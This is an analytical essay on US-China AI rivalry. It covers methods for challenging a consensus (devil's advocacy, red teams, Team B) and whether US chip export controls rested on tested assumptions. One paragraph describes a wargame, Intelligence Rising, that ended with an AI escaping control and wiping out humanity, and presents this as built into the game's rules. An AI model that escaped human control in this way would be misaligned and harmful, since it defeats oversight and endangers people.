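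Technologists make the opposite mistake and assume that Beijing sees AI as they do. A China analyst quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recalls that only people in San Francisco insisted that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips. Beijing had wanted the island for about seven decades before AI drew wide attention. But technologists see one danger that specialists can miss. If Chinese labs stay a few months behind American ones, they could reach AGI soon after them, even if Beijing never orders a race.

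### Whose predictions have held up

Dated claims are a fairer test than reputation, though only a few are precise enough to check. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition. In July 2024, Chang told Kuo (2024) that China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was "plausible, even probable".

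| Date | Claim | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman: China has an "AGI Manhattan Project" | No public evidence has appeared |
| 2021 | Hannas and Chang: China seeks a first-mover advantage through brain-inspired AI | The research continues, but China's best-known models are large language models built by companies |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: China could compete with American labs | Right so far, with Chinese models months behind |
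| July 2024 | Chang: China will probably lead in AI by 2030 | Too early to judge |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: Beijing centralises its computing power by mid-2026 | No sign of it by spring 2026 |
| 2025 | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke: no race to AGI, and an appetite for cooperation on risks | Supported by the two agreements with Trump, though official thinking about AGI may be changing |

On this short record, technologists have better predicted what Chinese labs could achieve, while the specialists who doubted a race have better predicted what Beijing would do. Hannas and Chang are hard to score because they were mostly describing research whose results may take decades. The claims in the table were all chosen after the fact, and none of the forecasters gave a probability. A better test would be to ask both groups now how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, Beijing will reserve a very large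 computing cluster for one lab or stop leading Chinese companies from releasing open models.

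## Choosing a procedure to challenge a consensus

Technologists and China specialists could correct some of each other's mistakes if someone got them to examine the same claim and made the result hard to ignore. Psychologists, business researchers and intelligence agencies have developed several procedures for challenging an agreed view. These vary widely in purpose and in the resources they require, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

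### Janis's remedies

Irving Janis drew up a list of remedies along with his theory of groupthink. The leader asks every member to criticise the plan and at first keeps her own preference to herself. She has separate groups work on the same question, and occasionally divides her own group into smaller ones. Members discuss the plan with trusted colleagues, and outside experts challenge it. At each meeting, someone argues the opposing case. If a rival is involved, the group spends a whole session on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions. After a tentative decision, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting where members can raise remaining doubts.

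These steps suit a group that has a leader, a decision to make and some time. They mostly take up the leader's time, though each outsider who sees the plan might leak it. They fail if the leader doesn't want criticism. President Johnson used to greet one adviser who had doubts about Vietnam with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The adviser could still speak, but everyone else knew not to take him seriously. An observer could spot this failure by checking whether the doubters' objections ever change a draft.

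### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In devil's advocacy, a group assigns someone to argue against its preferred view, even if that person agrees with it. The group first writes down its view. The advocate then rereads the evidence, including anything the group set aside, looks for more, and builds the best case she can for the opposite conclusion. The group tries to answer her and revises its view if it can't. The procedure may need only one capable person for a few days, and it suits a group in which nobody openly disagrees.

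In dialectical inquiry, one group sets out its recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and a second group reverses those assumptions and develops a rival recommendation from the same data. The groups debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, then write a final recommendation based on them. For example, one group could assume that Beijing is determined to reach AGI first, and the other that it mainly wants AI in factories. Both would have to explain the same five-year plan and chip spending.

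According to Cosier, the main difference is that dialectical inquiry requires a fully developed alternative, while devil's advocacy does not. Dialectical inquiry therefore takes more work, but it is more useful to someone who has to choose a policy. It fails when the second group privately agrees with the first and produces a weak alternative. A warning sign is a final document that blends the two positions without explaining why any assumption was dropped.

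Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had small groups of business students work on a strategy case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary consensus discussion. Both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either of the first two methods did significantly better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found a similar advantage among middle managers.

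Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry gave the best long-term results and the most satisfied participants. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

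These results favour organised disagreement over none. They are less useful for judging whether a group has understood a foreign government, because participants worked on set exercises lasting hours or days, and researchers mostly scored the quality of plans.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people respond differently to someone who is only playing a part. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments.

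In the first experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated by computer about compensation for an injured person. Everyone favoured a low award, under $150,000. Each participant then read scripted messages that seemed to come from the other three. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion and others believed the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical. Participants who believed the dissent was real thought about both sides of the case, while those who believed the person was playing devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position.

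The second experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published in 2001, measured the number and quality of solutions people found for a management problem. The dissenter was either authentic or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned case, and one known to believe it. Authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ in their effects, so even an advocate known to believe her case was less useful than an authentic dissenter once the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people see no point in trying to persuade someone who is acting.

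People tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and found that including someone who genuinely preferred another option reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did.

Nemeth's findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared devil's advocacy mainly with no organised challenge and she compared it with real disagreement. An assigned critic is probably better than none, but can also make a group more confident. The warning sign is that the group becomes surer of its view after the exercise without having looked for new information. An organiser who wants to challenge the race narrative would therefore do better to invite Kyle Chan or Paul Triolo than to ask a China hawk to imitate them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for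 Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one person who breaks a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if that person is wrong.

### Checking premises and imagining failure

A key assumptions check is one of the techniques American intelligence analysts learn from the CIA's 2009 guide *A Tradecraft Primer*. The check takes an hour or two.

1. Write down the conclusion.
2. List every premise it needs, including those nobody has stated.
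3. Ask of each premise why it must be true, how confident people are in it, and what evidence would overturn it.
4. Keep the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and watch for that evidence.

The conclusion that a two-year American lead would make the world safer, for example, depends on at least four premises: that chips largely determine who leads, that China can't catch up through theft, that Beijing wouldn't attack to prevent an American breakthrough, and that American labs would use the time to be careful. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is some evidence for the last premise, but if its rivals sped up in response, that would be evidence against it.

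The check is the easiest procedure for finding a premise that nobody has examined. It fails when every member overlooks the same premise, because nobody lists it. The check has probably failed if every premise on the list survives, or if nobody can name evidence that would change the conclusion. Asking an outsider to write the first list should help.

A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised, works better for testing a plan than a belief. The group imagines that its plan has failed completely. Each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons why, and the group then collects these one at a time and changes the plan to deal with the worst. It takes about half an hour. Officials who favoured chip controls could imagine that it is 2030 and Chinese labs are ahead, using chips made in China. Members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because everyone has the same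 task. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident. The exercise has failed if members list only bad luck as a cause or if the plan stays the same.

### How well the intelligence techniques work

American intelligence agencies call procedures like these structured analytic techniques. Congress required their use in 2004, after the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq weapons failure, but the agencies did little to test whether they worked. In a RAND report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found only a few relevant studies, with mixed results. In one pair of experiments, structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate in the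 first but had little effect in the second. RAND's own small review found that intelligence papers using the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. But nearly everyone the researchers interviewed said many analysts found the techniques too slow, and Artner and colleagues warned that the techniques could become "box-checking exercises".

The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She scores each piece of evidence from −2, if it strongly contradicts an explanation, to 2, if it strongly supports it. She then adds up only the negative scores, and the explanation whose total is closest to zero wins. Suppose that, on five pieces of evidence, explanation A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while explanation B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B wins because its total is −1 and A's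 is −2, even though four pieces of evidence strongly support A.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested this method on 50 British analysts. Half, chosen at random, had just learned the method and had to use it. All 50 estimated the chances that a man belonged to each of four invented tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 clues. The average error was 0.26 with the method and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have given an error of 0.33. Analysts who used the method were much better at recognising which clues were informative, but this didn't make their answers more accurate.

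This is good evidence against treating the method as a proven remedy. It is weaker evidence that the method is useless, since most of the analysts were inexperienced and the puzzle supplied exact probabilities, which nobody has for Beijing's intentions. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argued more broadly that correcting one bias can push people into its opposite, for example from overconfidence into excessive doubt, and that every extra step in an analysis can add random error.

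Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record of the reasoning that others can review later. This is an advantage in AI policy, where it is often hard to find out which premises anyone examined. More recently, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposed combining the techniques with forecasting methods, which could make the resulting judgements easier to score.

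AI systems can now act as critics too. Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin (2024) used a language model as a devil's advocate in groups that were making decisions with advice from another AI. When the devil's advocate argued against that advice, the groups seemed to judge better when to follow it. Today's models would argue far better than those of 2024. But a model told to object is still playing an assigned role, and if a frontier lab made it, that lab has a stake in the debate about racing. A model may be more useful for work that people tend to skip, such as tracing every footnote in a report or listing its unstated premises.

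### Estimates before discussion

The organiser asks each person privately for a probability and a short reason, then shows everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names. The group discusses the widest disagreements, everyone answers again in private, and the organiser averages the results. This takes each person an hour or two and suits questions with clear answers. People are less likely to copy the most senior person present because they give their first answer before hearing hers.

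Mandel and his co-authors measured how much arithmetic alone could improve the analysts' estimates. Only one of the four tribes could be correct, so each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% among analysts working without the method and 177% among those using it. The researchers adjusted each set of answers by the smallest amount that brought the total to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% come to 120%, so each answer falls by five points. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts.

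But averaging random answers reduced error by about as much, so most of this gain came from cancelling noise rather than pooling knowledge. Averaging did help real analysts, but not random guessers, rank the tribes in the right order. It does not remove mistakes that everyone shares. The procedure also fails if people recognise one another's reasons, which is likely in a small field. If answers converge in the second round and nobody can point to a new fact or argument, people have probably just moved towards the majority.

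### Red teams and the case of Team B

Besides attacking an assessment, a red team can try to think as a rival would. To find out how Beijing might respond to tighter chip controls, an organiser would recruit people who know Chinese politics and industry and give them the same information Chinese leaders have. The team would then decide how to respond, taking account of those leaders' aims, fears and rivals at home. Planners would write down their own prediction beforehand and then have to explain any difference between it and the team's decision.

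Red teaming takes experienced people and often weeks of work. *Red Teaming* (2019) says a red team also needs training and "top cover", a senior person who protects it. A team playing China may just imagine what Americans would do in China's place. This has probably happened if the players' reasons would sound natural in Washington but odd in Beijing. A team can also fail because its sponsor chose people who already agreed with him.

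In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed a rival analysis because it believed official estimates underrated Soviet progress on strategic weapons. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put the proposal off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three groups of outsiders, together known as Team B, received the same secret data as the government's analysts. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives.

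A Senate subcommittee reviewed the exercise two years later without judging which side was right about the Soviet Union. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) calls the use of outside critics legitimate and praises the technical groups for their real exchange with the analysts. It is much more critical of the group on objectives. Members of the advisory board had helped choose the participants, and the committee found that this group's make-up had "predetermined" the outcome. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes the arms-control official Paul Warnke, who said the group's members had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

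The procedure had other faults. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious outsiders. The group on objectives was supposed to write alternatives to the current estimate but spent much of its effort attacking old ones. Garbled, one-sided details leaked to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further than the committee and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the Pentagon and other departments could already dissent from an estimate, and often did.

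The group's membership affected its reasoning. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, though it had no evidence of this. A member who doubted the group's general view might have asked what evidence would count against it. The same question is worth asking of anyone who treats Chinese silence about AGI as a sign of a secret project.

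Even so, part of the group's criticism was fair. The CIA's declassified commentary, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the group's claim that the agencies always underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but accepts that analysts were putting too little effort into understanding Russian thinking. Team B's admirers still make this kind of argument. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints extracts from Team B's report and argues that some of the faults it identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

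A sponsor who wanted to discredit the race narrative could repeat the mistake by appointing only advocates of cooperation with China. The panel would probably find the narrative weak, and nobody could tell whether the evidence or the choice of members had produced that result. A better procedure would let each side pick half the panel, match the two halves in seniority, and require an alternative estimate as well as criticism.

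### The CIA Red Cell

Team B was a single exercise. Colby had wanted a more permanent system of formal devil's advocacy after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 surprised American intelligence. According to *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in a CIA journal, the agencies never put his plan into practice.

In September 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, created a standing unit called the Red Cell. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* dates his decision to the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. According to a passage on the blog Isegoria, Tenet told the unit's founders, "Tell me things others don't," and instructed them to make senior officials uncomfortable. Belfer Center's *Seeing Red* describes the unit as a small group of senior analysts who challenge conventional wisdom. It began with terrorism and later covered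 most regions and subjects. In one memo, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, its analysts considered what might happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

A standing unit is ready before a crisis, and its members don't have to risk their careers each time they disagree, because disagreeing is their job. But that role makes their objections less persuasive if Nemeth is right that people discount someone whose role is to object. CyberWire's *The Red Cell* quotes a description of the Red Cell's first members as people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". Busy officials may enjoy reading such work without changing their minds.

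The Red Cell was already a year old when the agencies wrote their estimate of Iraq's weapons, so employing professional sceptics did not ensure that anyone tested the estimate's main premise. Outsiders can't fairly judge the unit's record, because most of its work is secret. An agency could do so by counting how often the unit's writing led analysts to change a regular estimate, or at least to answer an objection in it.

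### Matching the procedure to the problem

| Problem | Procedure to try first | Main weakness | Without a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dissent | Anonymous estimates, then an invitation to real dissenters to explain their views | People may guess who wrote what | Works well by email |
| Shared sources | Dialectical inquiry, with a second group that uses different sources | The second group may not really disagree | Possible if someone pays both groups |
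| Unexamined premises | Key assumptions check, or a premortem if there is a plan | Members may share a blind spot | Works well in writing |
| Misreading a rival | Red team of people who know the rival, with members chosen by both sides | Players may think like Americans | Needs a sponsor and an audience |

The AI policy community has no chair who could hold back her own opinion or ask everyone to criticise a plan, so most of Janis's remedies would work only inside a particular office, lab or commission. Anonymous estimates suit the wider community best because they need only an organiser whom hawks and advocates of cooperation both trust. They would show whether there is as much agreement as people think. The organiser could then publish a list of the premises behind the race narrative and invite named people to say what would change their minds about each.

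Distance is a fairly small obstacle to challenging a consensus. Nemeth's participants communicated only by computer, and Valacich and Schwenk tested both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry online as well as in person. A bigger obstacle is that nobody in a dispersed community has to answer a challenge. Funders could change this by paying people who actually disagree to review influential reports, and by withholding the last part of each grant until the report's authors publish a reply.

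## Whether officials tested the assumptions behind chip controls

Officials who design a policy are easier to challenge than a scattered community, because their colleagues can demand an answer before the president decides. Biden's officials argued about chip controls for over a year before announcing them in October 2022, and both his administration and Trump's have revised them since. But officials can test the execution of a race with China, such as which chips to ban, without testing the premise that the United States should race at all.

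### The review before October 2022

The Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy (2026) describes a core group of officials who entered the White House already convinced that restrictions would be necessary. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also arrived with firm ideas. He recalls thinking that the United States had to invest in frontier technology to compete (The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, 2026).

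By the summer of 2021, the National Security Council's technology staff had written an internal strategy paper, which cabinet-level officials approved. The staff had worked with the Pentagon and the White House science office, and had informal channels to leading AI labs. The staff assumed AI would improve exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later.

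The Treasury objected most strongly to the controls. Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought China would catch up regardless, and that a ban would push it to build its own chip industry. China might then nearly match the United States without depending on it. Yellen and Adeyemo preferred to keep American technology inside Chinese systems, as leverage in later negotiations over AI. The Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative leaned the same way, against the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments. Biden sided with the council. The dispute slowed the decision and made the rollout more cautious, with regular updates instead of fixed limits.

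These dissenters were senior enough to press their objections, which counts against the claim that nobody challenged the policy. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies agreed that some controls were needed. Keeping China dependent was another way of competing with it, so as far as the public record shows, the review tested how to carry out the policy.

Treasury officials challenged one assumption behind the policy, that China could not soon make its own advanced chips. The council's side could cite research by CSET and the congressional AI commission, which had found that China lacked the expertise to build the machines needed to make them. Several people from CSET and the commission now worked in the White House, so officials were partly checking the plan against their own earlier work.

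Chris McGuire, one of those officials, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that he and his colleagues disagreed about how likely AI was to keep improving with more computing power. Some were certain it would, while he thought it was a strong possibility. All of them judged the controls worthwhile "no matter what". Considering the policy under both outcomes was sensible, but "no matter what" is also a warning sign, because a good check of assumptions should identify something that would change the decision.

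The council's staff expected the controls to damage relations with Beijing and thought slowing China was worth that damage. The Carnegie Endowment's account of the decision mentions no study of economic retaliation, such as the limits on critical minerals that China later imposed. Officials also worked in relative secrecy so that China would not learn how much they were planning. That was a good reason, but the secrecy must have limited how many outside experts could object.

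### The Situation Room exercise

Sullivan revealed in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (TIME, August 2025) that in 2022 he had started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". Sullivan listed participants from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, the White House science office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. He did not mention the Treasury, though his list may have been incomplete.

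The question, as Sullivan describes it, assumed a race. The exercise could still have led people to doubt that assumption if every version of the race had ended badly, but the results are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercise ended.

Sullivan has acknowledged that the exercise never tested whether the export controls would continue, because every scenario assumed they would. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, a January 2026 interview, a reporter asked whether any scenario had let the industry's interests override the government's. Sullivan admitted that officials "did not factor in the possibility" of a rollback, and said this might have been a failure of imagination. The mistake was understandable, since the first Trump administration had pioneered such controls, but within three years the assumption was wrong.

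It isn't clear what the exercise changed, or whether it took place before the October announcement. While in office, Sullivan became more worried that AI could go catastrophically wrong. As he left, he said Trump should try to work with Xi on a global AI framework, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Neither article attributes his views to the exercise.

TIME also describes a private game called Intelligence Rising, which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Both teams neglected safety research, and the game ended with an AI escaping control and wiping out humanity. The game may have given players a sense of urgency, as its moderator intended. But its designers believe that very powerful AI will arrive within a few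 years and will probably be dangerous, and they wrote those beliefs into the rules, so the game could not test them.

### Challenges from outside

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, publishes a series, modelled on the CIA's Red Cell, that aims to challenge groupthink in foreign policy. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), a paper in the series, argued that putting AI to work across the economy matters more than having the best model, and that China may already be years ahead in doing so. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. In one survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

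The two writers, both researchers at Oxford, were free to ask any question. They still advised the West on how to "win", so they changed the goal but kept the idea of a race. They also accept that semiconductors are China's main constraint, as defenders of the controls do. No official had to reply, and there is no public sign that the paper changed policy.

The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article on a national security site, goes further by rejecting the idea of a decisive race. It argues that AI has no single threshold that gives anyone a permanent advantage, and recommends narrow controls and enforced safety agreements, modelled on Cold War arms control. This directly challenges the premise, but again nobody in government had to answer it.

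Work at RAND has mostly helped officials compete better. In 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its B300 chip. RAND's Lennart Heim told The Wire China that even at half its normal performance, the chip would beat the H100 and far exceed Biden's limits. This was a useful warning about where to set the limit. Jim Mitre of RAND and Colin Kahl have questioned whether there is a single race, but they also want strict controls.

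Congress mostly asked whether the controls were strict enough. In 2023 Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. The committee criticised BIS for "too often" putting single companies' commercial interests ahead of national security. BIS tightened the rules that October and again in 2024, though it had its own reasons to do so. Andrew Lohn came closest to challenging the premise behind the controls when he told the US-China commission in April 2026 that China seemed to be running a different race.

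Officials were much better at finding faults in their own rules than at testing the assumptions behind them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that Nvidia stayed within the 2022 limits by slowing the connections between chips, and sold China the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS removed the limit on connection speed and cut the limit on processing power by two-thirds. It also found that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had linked a restricted factory to an unrestricted one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, and the 2024 rules covered factories joined in this way. On the public record, BIS treated each failure as a reason to tighten the rules, not as evidence about whether controls could work.

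### What a durable lead depends on

A key assumptions check can show how well the central claim has held up. The claim that denying China chips keeps the United States durably ahead depends on at least five assumptions:

1. A shortage of advanced chips makes Chinese models worse than they would otherwise be.
2. The controls keep Chinese labs from getting the chips, or renting their use, by other routes.
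3. China can't soon make enough good chips of its own.
4. Washington keeps the controls in place.
5. The American lead in models lasts, or grows.

### DeepSeek and the gap between models

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seemed to count against the first and last assumptions. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, had written a long essay supporting the controls when they were new. He began to doubt them after R1, because China had produced very good AI despite more than two years of controls.

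McGuire, who defends the controls, says R1 didn't surprise him, because in 2025 a lab could still build a good model with relatively few chips. He expects the controls to hurt more as frontier models need more computing power. Sullivan, another defender, points out that DeepSeek's chief executive has repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. Nvidia could also legally sell the A800 and H800 to China until October 2023, only 15 months before R1 appeared.

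The claim that controls work slowly predates R1, so it was not an excuse invented afterward. The CSIS paper, published around the end of 2024, already described the controls as designed to degrade China's AI "over time". But it gave no date by which the damage should show, so R1 could not prove the claim wrong.

The first assumption has held up well. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly pressed the Chinese government for access to Nvidia's H200, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary. They would have little reason to do that if they could build equally good models without the chip.

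The evidence on the size of the American lead is worse for defenders of the controls. Alvin Graylin thinks the lead has shrunk to two or three months. The Cipher Brief gives the same figure without a source, but this may not be a separate estimate, since the article also repeats Graylin's figure for China's share of industrial robots. Mallaby put the lead at three to six months in 2026, and in November Dario Amodei put it at rarely more than six to 12 months. These people may be measuring different things, but none of them describes a lead that has grown since 2022.

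Critics conclude that the controls failed. McGuire answers that without them China would have built some of the world's largest data centres, so America's lead should be compared with the lead it would otherwise have had. This is a fair point, but nobody can observe that hypothetical lead. Defenders can also answer almost any result by saying that the gap would have been even smaller without the controls.

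### Smuggling, rented computing and Chinese chips

The second assumption was false for most of the period. CSIS describes smuggled orders worth more than $100 million that included whole servers, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

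Renting computing power was even easier, because it was legal. McGuire acknowledged in 2026 that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. Mallaby called this a loophole bigger than the part of the policy that officials enforced. The best defence of allowing this is that Washington could in theory cut off access to an American cloud at any time, whereas it can't take back a chip.

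If Kratsios is right, Moonshot's behaviour supports both defenders and critics of the controls. The lab presumably needed the banned chips badly, since it broke the rules to get them, which supports the defenders, but it also got them, which supports the critics. Defenders often treat leaks as a flaw in enforcement that leaves the policy's logic intact, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the controls has to judge them with the leaks included.

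Defenders of the controls have a stronger case on Chinese production. The controls were meant to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Being able to make such a chip doesn't mean China can make millions of them, though. Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far short of domestic demand. Two months later David Sacks, an official in the same administration, criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Anthropic cites a low estimate of Huawei's output, which is closer to Lutnick's view.

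### The reversals on the H20 and H200

The fourth assumption failed in 2025. Biden's rules had left the H20 legal to sell to China, which McGuire calls an oversight. Trump blocked those sales in April, allowed them again in July, and then agreed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he approved sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%.

Trump's advisers hoped Nvidia would draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, depriving those companies of the money and experience they need to improve. Treasury had made a very similar argument in 2021 and 2022. Biden rejected it, but the next administration acted on it, and no public evidence shows that anyone had settled the earlier dispute.

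The results so far don't favour the theory that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American chips. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Beijing wanted its own AI supply chain long before the controls, and had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps. China has ordered few H200s. Supporters of the theory can reply that the test came too late, because by 2025 the controls and Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" had already convinced Beijing not to rely on American chips. They may be right, but then selling chips now would not restore that dependence.

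### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is an attempt to repair the second assumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 2,500 chips at the maximum performance the 2022 rules allowed. Existing data centres above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

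BIS (2026) says the measure is meant to stop anyone from using remote computing to get around "existing restrictions". It is another correction to how the controls are carried out. The Treasury, which had led the opposition to the original controls, helped write the measure, though under a different president and secretary.

Early reports support defenders of the controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a sudden tightening of Chinese developers' access to chips. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot say it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. With a year between releases, a lab's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.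 The average gap with the American frontier would therefore grow by about three months, even if each model were as close to the frontier at its release as before.

These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and chips aren't the only cause of delay. Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source said that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size. Critics could fairly cite this as a sign that scarcity makes Chinese labs more efficient.

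If the gap widens in 2027, both sides will argue about why. Comparing labs would help identify the cause. If the main reason is access to computing power, labs that rented a lot of it abroad should slow down much more than labs that trained on chips in China.

Some of the five assumptions have held up much better than others. Chips do constrain Chinese labs, and China can't yet make enough of them. But some chips reached China despite the controls, Washington reversed some of the controls, and the American lead in models did not grow. The policy as carried out has not produced a lasting lead. Washington has not yet given a stricter, steadier version a fair test, and it is doubtful whether it could sustain one.

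### What each side would count as failure

Neither side appears to have published what result, by what date, would prove it wrong. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" made such a test harder to set, because almost any lead is compatible with it. The older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead was easier to check.

| Claim | Result that should count against it | Set out in advance? |
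|---|---|---|
| Controls hurt China more each year (McGuire, CSIS) | The gap in models fails to widen after the leaks close | The delayed effect, yes, but with no date or size |
| Hardware will be an American advantage for "the next several years" (Chhabra) | Chinese labs get nearly as much computing power as American ones | Only a vague period |
| China will catch up regardless (Yellen's Treasury) | The gap widens for years under strict enforcement | No public date |
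| Selling chips keeps China dependent (Huang, Trump's advisers) | China declines the chips, or builds its own just as fast while buying them | No |

Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the controls, made his prediction about hardware in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* after joining Anthropic. The results in the table are inferences from each argument, and the people named might not accept them. Rhodium Group has come closest to a proper test. It estimated how large the US lead in computing power would be in 2027 and 2030 under loose and strict enforcement. Those estimates don't cover model quality, so supporters and critics of the November rule would need to add their own predictions, preferably before the February deadline.

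Officials may have done some of this testing in secret. The public knows about the 2022 exercise only because Sullivan mentioned it to a reporter about three years later, and the 2021 strategy paper remains internal. The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence that nobody tested the premise. A congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for the paper, the Treasury's objections and the results of the exercise, and check whether anyone had written down what would change their mind.
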